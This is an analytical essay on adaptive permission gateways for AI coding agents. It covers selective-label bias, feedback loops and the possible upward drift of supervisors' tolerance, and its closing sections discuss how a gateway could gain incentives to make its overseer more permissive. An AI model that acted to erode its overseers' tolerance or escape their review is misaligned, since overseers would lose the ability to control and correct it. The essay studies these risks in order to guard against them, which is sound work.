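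The mathematics partly supports the idea that a gateway can learn such a change correctly. Hardt proves that, when the gateway's influence is weak enough, retraining follows changes in the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. In the one-number gateway, that part is T₀. If a safer agent raises T₀ from 1 to 1.5 and the response strength is 0.5, the gateway's estimate rises from 2 to 3, which is the right direction but twice the increase that the improvement justifies. T₀ itself can also be wrong, because it includes any mistakes about danger that the supervisor would make without the gateway.

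A supervisor who approves more may also be overseeing the agent in another way, such as by interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often and concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. This kind of oversight helps only with mistakes that a developer can still undo.

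Determining whether permissiveness is justified requires measuring harm separately from approvals. Anthropic tried this with real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. But unlike an approval rate, this kind of measure would not improve just because supervisors became more tolerant.

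## What happens to actions the gateway no longer asks about?

Once the gateway allows an action automatically, the supervisor gets no chance to deny it, so a mistaken estimate can last indefinitely. The selection channel can cause this even if the supervisor's tolerance doesn't change.

### How a lucky run becomes permanent

Suppose a gateway keeps a separate count for each kind of action. It predicts approval with probability (approvals + 1)/(answers + 2), a standard estimate that starts at one half. It lets the action run without asking once this passes 0.9, and for simplicity it never blocks anything. Nine approvals with no denials are enough, because 10/11 is about 0.91. Each denial raises the number of approvals needed by nine.

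Suppose a developer approves 80% of deployments to a test server. That is below the cut-off of 0.9, so the gateway should keep asking. But there is a 13% chance that the first nine answers are all approvals, and a 19% chance that the prediction eventually passes 0.9. Once it does, the prompts stop and every deployment runs, including the one in five that the developer would have denied. If the prompts had continued, the prediction would have fallen back towards 80%.

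If chance instead makes the prediction too low, the gateway keeps asking, and further answers correct the error. Suppose the developer approves 98% of requests to read log files but happens to deny the first two. The prediction drops to 25%, so the gateway keeps asking, and it stops after 27 approvals. The only harm is some unnecessary prompts.

A gateway that discards old answers is more likely to stop prompting because of a chance run of approvals. If it uses only the last nine answers, nine approvals in a row at any time will end the prompts.

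| Share the developer would approve | Chance the gateway ever allows it, counting all answers | Average prompts before the gateway allows it, counting the last nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1,022 |
| 70% | 4.6% | 79 |
| 80% | 19% | 32 |

With the short memory, the gateway eventually allows all three.

### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers call this kind of gap in the data the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody can test a prediction about the people the judge kept in jail. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model that does well on them may do badly on the rest. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a much older version in medicine, called verification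 bias. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, the accuracy they calculate for a cheaper test can be wrong.

A gateway's data can lack two things about an action, the supervisor's answer and whether the action is damaging. When the gateway allows an action without asking, nobody learns what the supervisor would have answered, although somebody could still find out whether the action did damage. When the supervisor denies an action, the answer is known, but not whether the action would have done damage. When the gateway blocks an action without asking, both are unknown.

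These gaps make a gateway's track record misleading. Comparing its predictions with the answers to prompts tests it only on actions where its predictions were uncertain. This leaves out the actions that ran unattended, which matter most for safety. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a decision system come from the same system that people want to improve.

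Statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling by weighting. If a gateway asked about one in ten installs at random, each answer could stand for ten installs. But weighting requires every case to have some chance of getting a label, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption when past decisions determine which cases get labels. The assumption is false for a gateway with fixed cut-offs, because it never asks about actions above the upper cut-off.

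Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method relies on differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would hold, so their outcomes can stand in for those of similar defendants the strict judge did hold. A gateway with one supervisor has no such differences to use. It could use answers from another developer whose gateway still asks about these actions, but those answers would reflect that developer's tolerance rather than the supervisor's.

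### The hot stove effect in reverse

Human learning has a similar trap, which Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they end up biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back and find out that it is good, while someone who has a lucky meal at a bad one does go back and finds out that it is bad.

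A gateway does the opposite, because it stops collecting answers when an action looks acceptable. Mistaken doubt keeps producing prompts, and mistaken trust persists.

Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias changes direction in this way. In one example, a learner takes two readings of a quantity with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two readings average above 0, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below 0, because one extra reading does little to correct a low start. If the learner instead takes ten more readings after a low start and one more after a high start, the bias is +0.14. A gateway is more extreme because it takes no more readings after a good enough start. With ten more after a low start and none after a high one, Denrell's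 formula gives a bias of +0.24.

Those learners take simple averages, whereas Ou's gateway uses Bayesian inference, which accounts for how few answers an estimate is based on. Denrell shows that Bayesian estimates are right on average across many cases, no matter how the learner decides when to stop, if its starting assumptions are correct. More than half of the estimates can still be too high, balanced by a smaller number that are much too low.

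The counting gateway's prediction would be correct if approval rates for different kinds of action were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as it assumes. The developer would then approve slightly over 90% of what the gateway allows, because actions approved 99% of the time would make up for the deployments. But the gateway can't check this assumption on actions it has stopped asking about, and it can't detect whether the developer later becomes stricter about them.

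Slower learning would prevent some of these mistakes. But Denrell and March found that the protections against the hot stove effect also make people persist longer with options that really are bad. Similarly, a gateway that learned more slowly would ask more often about actions that really are acceptable.

### Ou's simulation

Ou tested the full gateway on an artificial agent with 18 tools, eight levels of resource sensitivity and seven kinds of task. The simulated supervisor has a fixed opinion of each action, plus trust that builds up, levels off and abruptly resets at decision 750. While trust is low, the supervisor vetoes irreversible actions on sensitive resources. The gateway has no direct access to the trust or the veto and has to infer them from the supervisor's answers. The gateway's questions don't change the supervisor, so the simulation isolates the selection channel.

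Ou ran 1,500 decisions six times. The gateway learned from the first 560. Ou used the next 490 to choose the cut-offs, with a limit on wrongly allowed actions, and kept the cut-offs fixed for the last 450 while the estimates continued to update.

| | Middle 490 decisions | Last 450 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 68% | 64% |
| Accuracy of automatic decisions | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 0.3% |
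| Referred to the supervisor | 32% | 36% |

A simpler gateway that learned about each tool separately decided almost everything automatically, with about 70% accuracy. Most of its mistakes were needless blocks, since its false-allow rates were only 2.7% and 0.7%. Sharing evidence between similar actions mainly prevented these blocks. The low false-allow rate of Ou's gateway is also partly due to the limit Ou imposed when choosing the cut-offs.

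Shared evidence can fill some of the gaps that selection leaves. Ou's gateway made the right decision about writing a file to a test folder 98.7% of the time, although it had never asked about that combination. The simpler gateway was right 66.7% of the time, and the spread is consistent with it being right in four runs and wrong in two.

After the learning phase, Ou's gateway prompted the supervisor 508 times in 940 decisions, about 1.8 times fewer than if it had asked every time. The referral rates in the table imply only about 315 prompts. Ou doesn't explain the difference, but the gateway may have used wider cut-offs before the tuning.

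Ou then tested whether the ask region is a good way to choose which actions to ask about. With the same number of prompts, a gateway that asked only when it was unsure predicted 76.5% of the supervisor's decisions correctly, while one that asked at random predicted 78.4%. The results varied by several points between runs, so random asking may not be better. But targeting uncertain actions, the supposed advantage of an ask region, brought no visible benefit.

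According to Ou, actions leave the ask region once the gateway is confident about them, and it then never updates those estimates. If the supervisor's tolerance for these actions silently resets, the gateway does not detect the change. Missed resets cannot be the whole reason for the poor result, because in a follow-up with five runs, random asking led by 3.3 points even when tolerance never reset, and by only 0.4 points when it did. Early mistakes that nobody had a chance to correct would explain a deficit in both cases.

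The gateway reacted to the reset overall, with the share of actions it allowed falling sharply after decision 750 and then recovering. The 99.7% accuracy was measured over a period that began 300 decisions after that decision. The loss of trust appears to have affected many kinds of action at once, so denials inside the ask region also carried information about actions outside it. If a developer became stricter only about package installs, and installs already ran unattended, the remaining prompts would give little sign of the change.

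Under the model's own formula, discounting old answers should eventually generate new questions, although Ou writes that it does not itself do so. An estimate without recent evidence returns to the starting guess, which triggers a prompt. Suppose a package install has a best guess of 2 and a variance of 0.25, in a gateway whose starting guess is 0 with a variance of 2. If λ, which controls forgetting, is 200 decisions, the predicted probability falls below 0.9 after about 33 decisions without new evidence. If λ is 2,000, it takes about 333. Approvals of similar actions can delay this further, so a long λ may leave a mistake in place for most of a project, while a short λ makes the gateway keep asking about actions it already predicted correctly.

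### The trade-off between questions and mistakes

No way of choosing questions avoids this problem entirely. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study a program that sees the correct answer only when it declines to decide, in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. The gateway is in the same position if we treat the supervisor's answer as correct. They prove that the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of unnecessary questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of decisions.

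Imagine 10,000 package installs and two developers. Alice approves every install, while Bob denies 1% of them for reasons the gateway can't observe. If the gateway asks 100 times, there is a 37% chance that Bob approves all 100, leaving the gateway unable to distinguish him from Alice. Gangrade and colleagues' bound implies that a gateway that averages only 100 prompts with Alice must let through, on average, at least 12 installs that Bob would have denied. If it averages ten prompts with Alice, and Bob denies 10% of installs, the minimum rises to 134.

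Their own algorithm asks about actions at random, at a fixed rate, and discards any decision rule found to make a mistake. Random questions are useful because they include actions the algorithm is confident about.

### Asking once on Android

Real people's decisions on Android phones give some idea of how often this kind of mistake happens. Since version 6, Android has asked the user the first time an app requests a certain kind of data, such as location, and has applied the answer to later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), 131 people used modified phones for at least 20 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. The phones kept asking after an ordinary phone would have stopped, so the researchers could compare each person's first answer with later ones.

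For the median participant, the first answer matched later answers 84.6% of the time. The rate was 93.3% among the roughly half who allowed or denied nearly everything, but only 64.5% among those who made more varied decisions. Their later answers could differ without any change in their tolerance, because the circumstances had changed. A person may want a map app to have access to their location while they are using it, but not when it is running in the background an hour later.

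Participants knew their answers would not block anything, so they may have denied more actions than they would in practice. The study still measures something that a gateway's own records can't show.

At the median, asking once would have allowed 6.6% of requests against the person's wishes and denied 5.0% that the person wanted to allow. The two figures are similar because the rule makes a first denial as permanent as a first approval. A gateway with an ask region keeps asking about many of the mistakenly denied actions, so it should correct more of the mistaken denials and leave more of the mistaken approvals in place.

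Better prediction can make both kinds of mistake less common. Wijesekera and colleagues built a model that used the context and the person's earlier decisions to predict their answer, and prompted them only when the prediction was uncertain. It predicted people's answers correctly 96.8% of the time.

### Patrols that find what they look for

In some systems, selection makes an early error grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day, a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. A colour with more balls gets more patrols, which find more crime and so add more balls.

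Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The share of patrols each receives still settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

When the rates differ even slightly, one neighbourhood eventually gets nearly all the patrols. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one and 11% in the other, the second's share of patrols approaches 100%, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

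In this example, the number of balls for the 11% neighbourhood grows roughly as the other neighbourhood's number raised to the power 1.1. If the two start with equal numbers, the 11% neighbourhood will have nine-tenths of the balls only after the police have recorded billions of crimes. On any realistic timescale, the starting data and early luck matter more than the one-point difference.

Patrols concentrate in one neighbourhood faster when crime rates differ more and the urn has a shorter memory. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with drug crime figures from Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. The top one should have received 57% of patrols, in proportion to the estimated crime rates, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them. Ensign and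 colleagues also propose a correction that discards some of the crimes found in heavily patrolled places.

Unlike police, who return to places where they find something, a gateway stops requesting approval for the kinds of action that get approved. An error in the urn grows as new data arrives, but an automatically allowed action produces no data, so an error about it stays the same. The counting gateway may wrongly allow deployments for years without becoming more confident about them. Selection alone therefore explains lasting mistakes better than it explains runaway permissiveness, which has to reinforce itself.

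### Why complaints correct blocks better than approvals

Ensign and colleagues' model also uses crimes that residents report. These reports limit the runaway because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and residents report crimes at the true rates, their formula gives the neighbourhood with the 11% rate 53.6% of patrols instead of 100%, which is close to the correct 52.4% but still too high.

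The gateway has a similar second source of information about its blocks. A blocked action produces no prompt, so in principle a mistaken block could last as long as a mistaken approval, but a developer whose deployment doesn't run will usually notice and complain. Claude Code's auto mode makes this easy with a "Recently denied" tab, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, lists each blocked action and lets the user tell the agent to try it again. After several blocks, Claude Code also offers to help the user describe which code repositories and services they trust, so that it stops blocking routine work. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto have included a block, so users there get regular opportunities to object.

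The documentation doesn't describe a matching list of actions that auto mode allowed but the user might regret. Users can add stricter rules and read the session's transcript, but they first need a reason to do so.

This difference can make a gateway more permissive even if its supervisor never changes. Suppose it starts with 100 kinds of action that it wrongly blocks and 100 that it wrongly allows. If the developer notices and corrects 80 of the blocks but only five of the approvals, 20 wrong blocks and 95 wrong approvals remain. The gateway now makes fewer mistakes and agrees with the developer more often, but it also allows 75 more kinds of action than it did at the start.

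## Can approvals push tolerance steadily upward?

Approvals could push tolerance upward if each one made the supervisor slightly more willing to approve the next action. Nobody has measured whether this happens. The best-developed models of this process come from research on recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for people and learn from what people click. The comparison has a serious weakness, because a recommender shows people more of what they like, while a gateway stops showing its supervisor the kinds of action they approve. For tolerance to keep rising under a gateway, the effect would have to spread from one kind of action to the next.

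### Interests that grow with clicks

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give each item a number μ for how much it interests the user. In their simulations, a user who sees the item clicks on it with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 means an even chance of a click, and 2 means 88%. A click raises the user's interest in that item by a step δ. If the user sees the item and doesn't click, interest falls by δ. The average change per showing is therefore

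δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above 50% and negative when p is below 50%. A user who slightly likes an item tends to come to like it more, which makes the next click more likely.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and interest starts at 0.5, so the user clicks 62% of the time. After 500 showings, they will click about 97% of the time. If interest starts at 0.1, so the user clicks 52% of the time, the outcome is much less predictable. There is about a one in six chance that early bad luck pushes interest down instead, and the user ends up hardly ever clicking on the item.

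Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They measure the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ by squaring the change in interest for each item, adding the squares and taking the square root. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given limit at some point, even if it later shrinks, and strongly degenerate if it is certain to eventually stay above any given limit.

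Two theorems give conditions under which interest in an item degenerates if the recommender never stops showing it. Interest is weakly degenerate if each showing has some chance of raising it when it is at or above some level, and some chance of lowering it when it is at or below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single change exceeds a fixed size, and that the average change is clearly upward when interest is high enough and clearly downward when it is low enough. Under these stronger conditions, interest goes to plus or minus infinity.

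Even a self-correcting interest meets the weak condition. If δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as it might for someone who has seen enough of a subject, and the average change pulls interest back toward 0. With steps of 0.01, interest would then rarely move more than 0.3 from 0. It is still weakly degenerate because a long enough run of chance steps in one direction must happen eventually, though not in any realistic time. Only strong upward degeneracy resembles runaway permissiveness.

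### Five simulated recommenders

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each showing a user five out of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. They ranked the recommenders by how quickly the user's interests moved away from their starting values, averaged over 30 runs.

| Speed | Recommender | Items it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ, which it knows |
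| 2 | Oracle | Those that currently interest the user most, which it knows |
| 3 | Thompson sampling | Those that score highest in a random draw from its uncertain estimates of the click rates |
| 4 | Upper confidence bound | Those with high estimated click rates, plus a bonus for items it has rarely shown |
| Slowest | Random | Any five |

The paper draws each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items are self-correcting. It applies the strong theorem to every item, but the theorem holds only for items with a positive δ.

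When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the Oracle's ranking, interests degenerated faster. Without noise, the Oracle keeps showing the items that interested the user most at the start, which may have small steps. With noise, it also shows other items, and those with large steps soon rise to the top and stay there. Adding more noise slowed degeneration again because the recommender spread its recommendations over more items, but even the Random recommender did not prevent degeneration.

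A steady supply of new items did prevent this for the three recommenders other than the Oracles, because no single item appeared often enough for its appeal to run away. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many times a user sees any item whose appeal is self-reinforcing.

### When one interest affects another

In Jiang's model, a click on one item does not affect interest in any other. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues criticise this in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) because real recommenders infer from one click what else a person will like. In their model, items have features, such as a film's genre and length, and the recommender learns how much the user values each one. When a user likes one item, the recommender predicts that similar items will appeal to them more.

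Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this system's only fixed point is a user with no preferences at all, and any departure from it keeps growing. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the user's actual reaction is always somewhat more extreme than the recommender predicts. For a moderately sensitive user, an item with a predicted 67% chance of being liked has an actual chance of about 83%. The recommender raises its prediction, but the user's reaction moves further ahead. The one-number gateway behaves the same way when T₀ is 0 and the response strength is above 1.

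One simulation by Kalimeris and colleagues is a closer match to a gateway. It had 100,000 items, 1% of them representing problematic content, and users whose tastes leaned towards that content. The recommender initially favoured ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones. These acted as a "bridge", and over time the recommender showed more and more problematic items, even when they made up only 0.1% of all items. Slower learning weakened the effect. However, the simulated users were inclined towards the problematic items from the start, whereas a supervisor who would deny risky deployments has to change before a similar bridge can lead to such deployments.

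Preferences can also change without growing indefinitely. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's tastes as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Showing the person an item they like turns this direction towards the item, and showing them one they dislike turns it away. If a recommender shows the same item repeatedly, the person's tastes end up pointing straight at it or straight away from it, depending on their initial reaction. With a step size of 0.1, an initial affinity of 0.2 for an item, on a scale from −1 to 1, rises to 0.81 after 20 showings. Dean and Morgenstern also prove that a suitable random mix of items can keep tastes close to where they started, provided that the available items are varied enough and the person becomes less impressionable over time.

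### Evidence from real platforms

These models assume that exposure changes preferences. Field experiments suggest that it can, but the measured changes are small.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, people watched a political video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the previous video, while others saw an even balance. The one-sided lists changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions about gun control or the minimum wage. The largest statistically significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

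The fourth experiment tested gradual escalation, which is close to what a steady rise in tolerance would involve. Some people watched increasingly extreme videos, and others watched videos that stayed equally extreme throughout. Escalation had no detectable extra effect. But sessions in the choice experiments averaged about 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects over months or years.

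A longer experiment did find a change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users of the social network X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite change in people who had already been using it, perhaps partly because they kept following the accounts they had found through it.

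This shows that weeks of selected exposure can shift opinions, but it doesn't show that the shift reinforces itself. X's algorithm promoted conservative content, so it could have pushed opinions in one direction without amplifying what each user already thought.

A brief change in what a recommender shows can also have lasting effects without changing anyone's tastes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese video platform that spent a week promoting clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. The platform boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. until each viewer in the treatment group had received one. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use remained higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had detected an existing interest in celebrities and started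 to serve it. Similarly, if a gateway's approval rate rose after a change in its prompts, the gateway might have detected tolerance that its supervisors already had.

Simulated users may also be easier to lead than real ones. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly extreme content. Records of real users, however, suggest that most people reach such content by other means. Supervisors have less freedom than viewers because they cannot pick a different prompt, and their readiness to approve a configuration change may be easier to shift than their opinion on gun control. The small effects on political opinions are therefore only weak evidence that a supervisor's tolerance would stay the same.

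### Why approved actions drop out

Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often supervisors see actions they have come to accept. An adaptive gateway does this automatically, because it stops prompting supervisors about actions they have approved.

If the gateway stops asking once the approval rate reaches 90%, tolerance can't keep rising through feedback confined to one kind of action. Suppose a developer's tolerance for package installs starts at 1 on Ou's scale, meaning they approve 84% of installs. Each approval raises this tolerance by 0.01, each denial lowers it by 0.01, and the gateway tracks it exactly. Tolerance tends to rise until it reaches 1.28, where the approval rate is 90%. The gateway then stops asking, so the developer's answers can't raise tolerance any further. In Jiang's model, the same tolerance could grow without limit.

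For tolerance to keep rising, approving installs must also make the developer more willing to approve something riskier, such as changes to configuration files. Wang and colleagues describe how Codex and Google's Gemini CLI already prompt the user to extend the agent's access when it needs to go beyond its current scope. Each approval widens that scope, so the next such request has to be for access beyond it.

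Ou's gateway spreads its estimates between similar actions, but it is conjecture that a supervisor's tolerance spreads in the same way.

### The approval rate at which tolerance rises

Suppose that each approval raises the supervisor's general tolerance by δ and each denial lowers it by δ′. If the supervisor approves a share a of prompts, the average change per prompt is

aδ − (1 − a)δ′

Tolerance rises when

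a > δ′/(δ + δ′)

If each approval raises tolerance by as much as each denial lowers it, tolerance stays level on average when users approve 50% of requests. Claude Code's users approve 97%, so to keep tolerance from rising, each denial would have to lower it by about 32 times as much as each approval raises it (0.97/0.03 ≈ 32.3).

A high approval rate alone therefore can't show that tolerance is rising. A developer who has just stopped an agent from deleting a database might remember that denial much longer than 32 routine approvals. Approving a harmless command might also have no effect, in which case δ is 0 and tolerance can only fall.

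The equal-steps version is a poor fit for the code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed. They approved only about a third of the agents' pull requests, so their approval rate should have fallen, but it rose. If their own decisions caused the rise, rather than better code, an approval must have moved them at least about twice as far as a denial.

The 97% figure also comes from prompts that no adaptive gateway had filtered. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 and accurate predictions, the approval rate in the ask region cannot exceed 90%, so a denial that outweighs nine approvals is always enough to keep tolerance from climbing. In practice the rate would usually be lower, because the ask region also contains actions that the supervisor mostly denies.

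### An illustrated climb

A simple model shows roughly how such a climb would go. Every action has a risk r on the same scale as the supervisor's tolerance T, and the supervisor approves it with probability Φ(T − r). The gateway has the exact value of T and asks the supervisor about any action with an approval probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The ask region therefore covers risks within 1.28 of T, and it moves up as T rises.

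Risky actions are usually rarer than safe ones, so the ask region contains more actions that the supervisor will probably approve than actions they will probably deny. If actions become 2.7 times rarer with each unit of risk, the supervisor approves 67% of prompts. That rate stays the same as tolerance rises, because the whole ask region moves up with it. If actions of every risk were equally common, the approval rate would be 50% and, with equal steps up and down, tolerance would wander without a trend.

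With δ and δ′ both at 0.01, tolerance then rises by an average of 0.0034 per prompt, or one unit every 295 prompts. The prompts also become scarcer as the ask region moves towards rarer actions. If the developer starts with 30 prompts a day, the climb slows down like this:

| Rise in tolerance | Days needed | Prompts per day at the end |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 unit | 17 | 11 |
| From 1 to 2 units | 46 | 4 |
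| From 2 to 3 units | 125 | 1.5 |

After about four months, the gateway would run actions without prompting the developer, even though the developer would originally have denied them nine times in ten. If δ and δ′ were 0.001 instead, this would take more than three years. No data exist for choosing between these values, and the assumption that every approval counts equally is probably too simple. The model does show that tolerance can rise without accelerating. In Jiang's model, a rising interest produces more clicks and therefore rises faster, whereas here the approval rate stays constant and the number of prompts falls.

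Under the same assumptions, a developer who answered every prompt by hand would become more tolerant faster than one using the gateway. At a 97% approval rate, each prompt would raise tolerance by 0.0094 on average, nearly three times as much as under the gateway, and there would be many more prompts. But a smaller rise in tolerance can do more damage under the gateway, because the newly accepted actions run unattended, while a developer approving by hand can still deny each risky action.

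Slow learning left Kalimeris and colleagues' simulated user better off, but in this model it makes the supervisor's tolerance rise faster. A gateway whose estimate lags one unit behind the supervisor's tolerance keeps asking about actions that the supervisor already accepts readily. The approval rate in the ask region is then 89% instead of 67%, so each prompt pushes tolerance up more than twice as fast. The slow gateway still protects against the effects of higher tolerance for a while, because it takes longer to start letting risky actions run.

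Random questions about allowed actions also raise tolerance as a side effect. They help a gateway find actions it has wrongly allowed, but if its estimates are right, the supervisor approves at least 90% of the allowed actions it asks about. If an approval raises tolerance by as much as a refusal lowers it, each of these questions adds at least 0.008 to tolerance on average. Random questions about blocked actions would lower tolerance.

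### What would stop the climb

Mishaps that the developer notices are the most natural limit on tolerance. If each one lowers their tolerance by 0.5, one per 100 approvals would cancel the upward drift in the illustrated climb. As tolerance rises, the approved actions become riskier and mishaps more frequent, so the climb should eventually stop.

The level at which tolerance stops rising depends on how much harm the developer notices. If harm becomes ten times as likely with every two units of risk, the tolerance of a developer who notices only a tenth of the harm would rise two units higher than that of one who notices all of it. Copied passwords and leaked data are easy to miss, so noticing harm could limit tolerance for deletions but do little to limit tolerance for leaks. It also limits tolerance only after some damage has occurred.

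Hard limits can stop tolerance from rising without any damage occurring. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* includes such limits, called deny rules, in a design that classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. If a gateway may never allow deployments to the live website, no number of approved test deployments can change that.

However, a limit that blocks actions doesn't stop tolerance from rising below it. In the model, the limit removes the riskiest prompts, which the supervisor would deny most often. By the time the supervisor's tolerance equals the highest permitted risk, the approval rate in the ask region has risen from 67% to 77%. Tolerance keeps rising until every permitted action runs unattended. If somebody then removes the limit to finish an urgent job, the supervisor is more willing to approve actions beyond it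 than they were when they set it.

Tolerance might also drift back towards its original level, for example when the developer takes a break or moves to a different project. If it returned by 1% of the gap each day, the climb in the table would stop about 1.8 units above the starting point. At 10% a day, it would stop about 0.6 units above it. As tolerance rises, fewer prompts arrive and the pull back gets stronger, so the climb eventually stops.

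Nobody knows how strongly supervisors' tolerance tends to return to its earlier level. On X, opinions did not move back during seven weeks without the algorithm, although people still followed the accounts it had led them to. A developer's standing permissions could have a similar effect, because they let risky actions keep running without a prompt. Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish between approving an action once and granting permission for a session or longer. After a one-off approval, the developer can still answer differently the next day, when their tolerance may have fallen again.

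## Could the gateway gain from making its supervisor more tolerant?

A gateway could gain from a more tolerant supervisor if its designers scored it over weeks on how rarely it interrupts. A more tolerant supervisor needs fewer prompts, so anything that raised tolerance today would improve the score later. Ou's gateway fits its estimates to past answers and has no such score. Repeated approvals could still raise its supervisor's tolerance, but only as a side effect.

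A side effect could equally make the supervisor stricter or more tolerant, but if a gateway gains from tolerance, its training will tend to favour whatever increases it, including methods nobody designed. Nobody has tested an approval gateway for this, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from simulated recommenders and chatbots.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing their own future data. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by learning what its readers like. Its score can also rise if their tastes become more predictable, or if the unpredictable readers leave.

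An accuracy score creates the same possibility for a gateway. If a supervisor approves 84% of some kind of action, even a perfect estimate of that rate has an average squared error of 0.13 per answer. At 98%, the error is 0.02. A supervisor who denied nearly everything would be just as predictable, so accuracy alone rewards a gateway for having an extreme supervisor, whether lax or strict.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if no amount of training would lead the learner to act on it. Fitting a model to past answers usually hides the incentive to change people, because each fit treats those answers as fixed. But changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the model is still scored the same way.

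Researchers have built two small tests for this. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. A learner that does this fails the test.

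Learners given ordinary training almost always passed the test. They often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The copying favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made the task easier, even though no individual learner took later rounds into account.

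A company could create the same incentive by hand if it gave several versions of a gateway to different groups of developers for a month and kept the version with the fewest prompts. A version that happened to make its developers laxer would have an advantage, and the company would see only that it interrupted people less.

In the other test, defecting earns a learner half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its score by a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the immediate reward should defect. Yet Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, without any population-based training. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −½. A gateway trained on weekly results could make a similar error by crediting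 this week's permissive settings with the tolerance that earlier permissive weeks produced.

Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner inherited the effects of another's choices. This greatly reduced failures in both tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, users' interests shifted by design, and population-based training made them shift faster and further. Rotation would also be awkward for a personal gateway, which learns about one particular supervisor.

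### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase its total reward over time. It defines user tampering as changing users' opinions as part of a strategy to increase later engagement. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect users' preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. The recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

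By this definition, Ou's gateway does not tamper with its supervisor even if it changes them, because given the same record of answers, it would make the same decision in either world.

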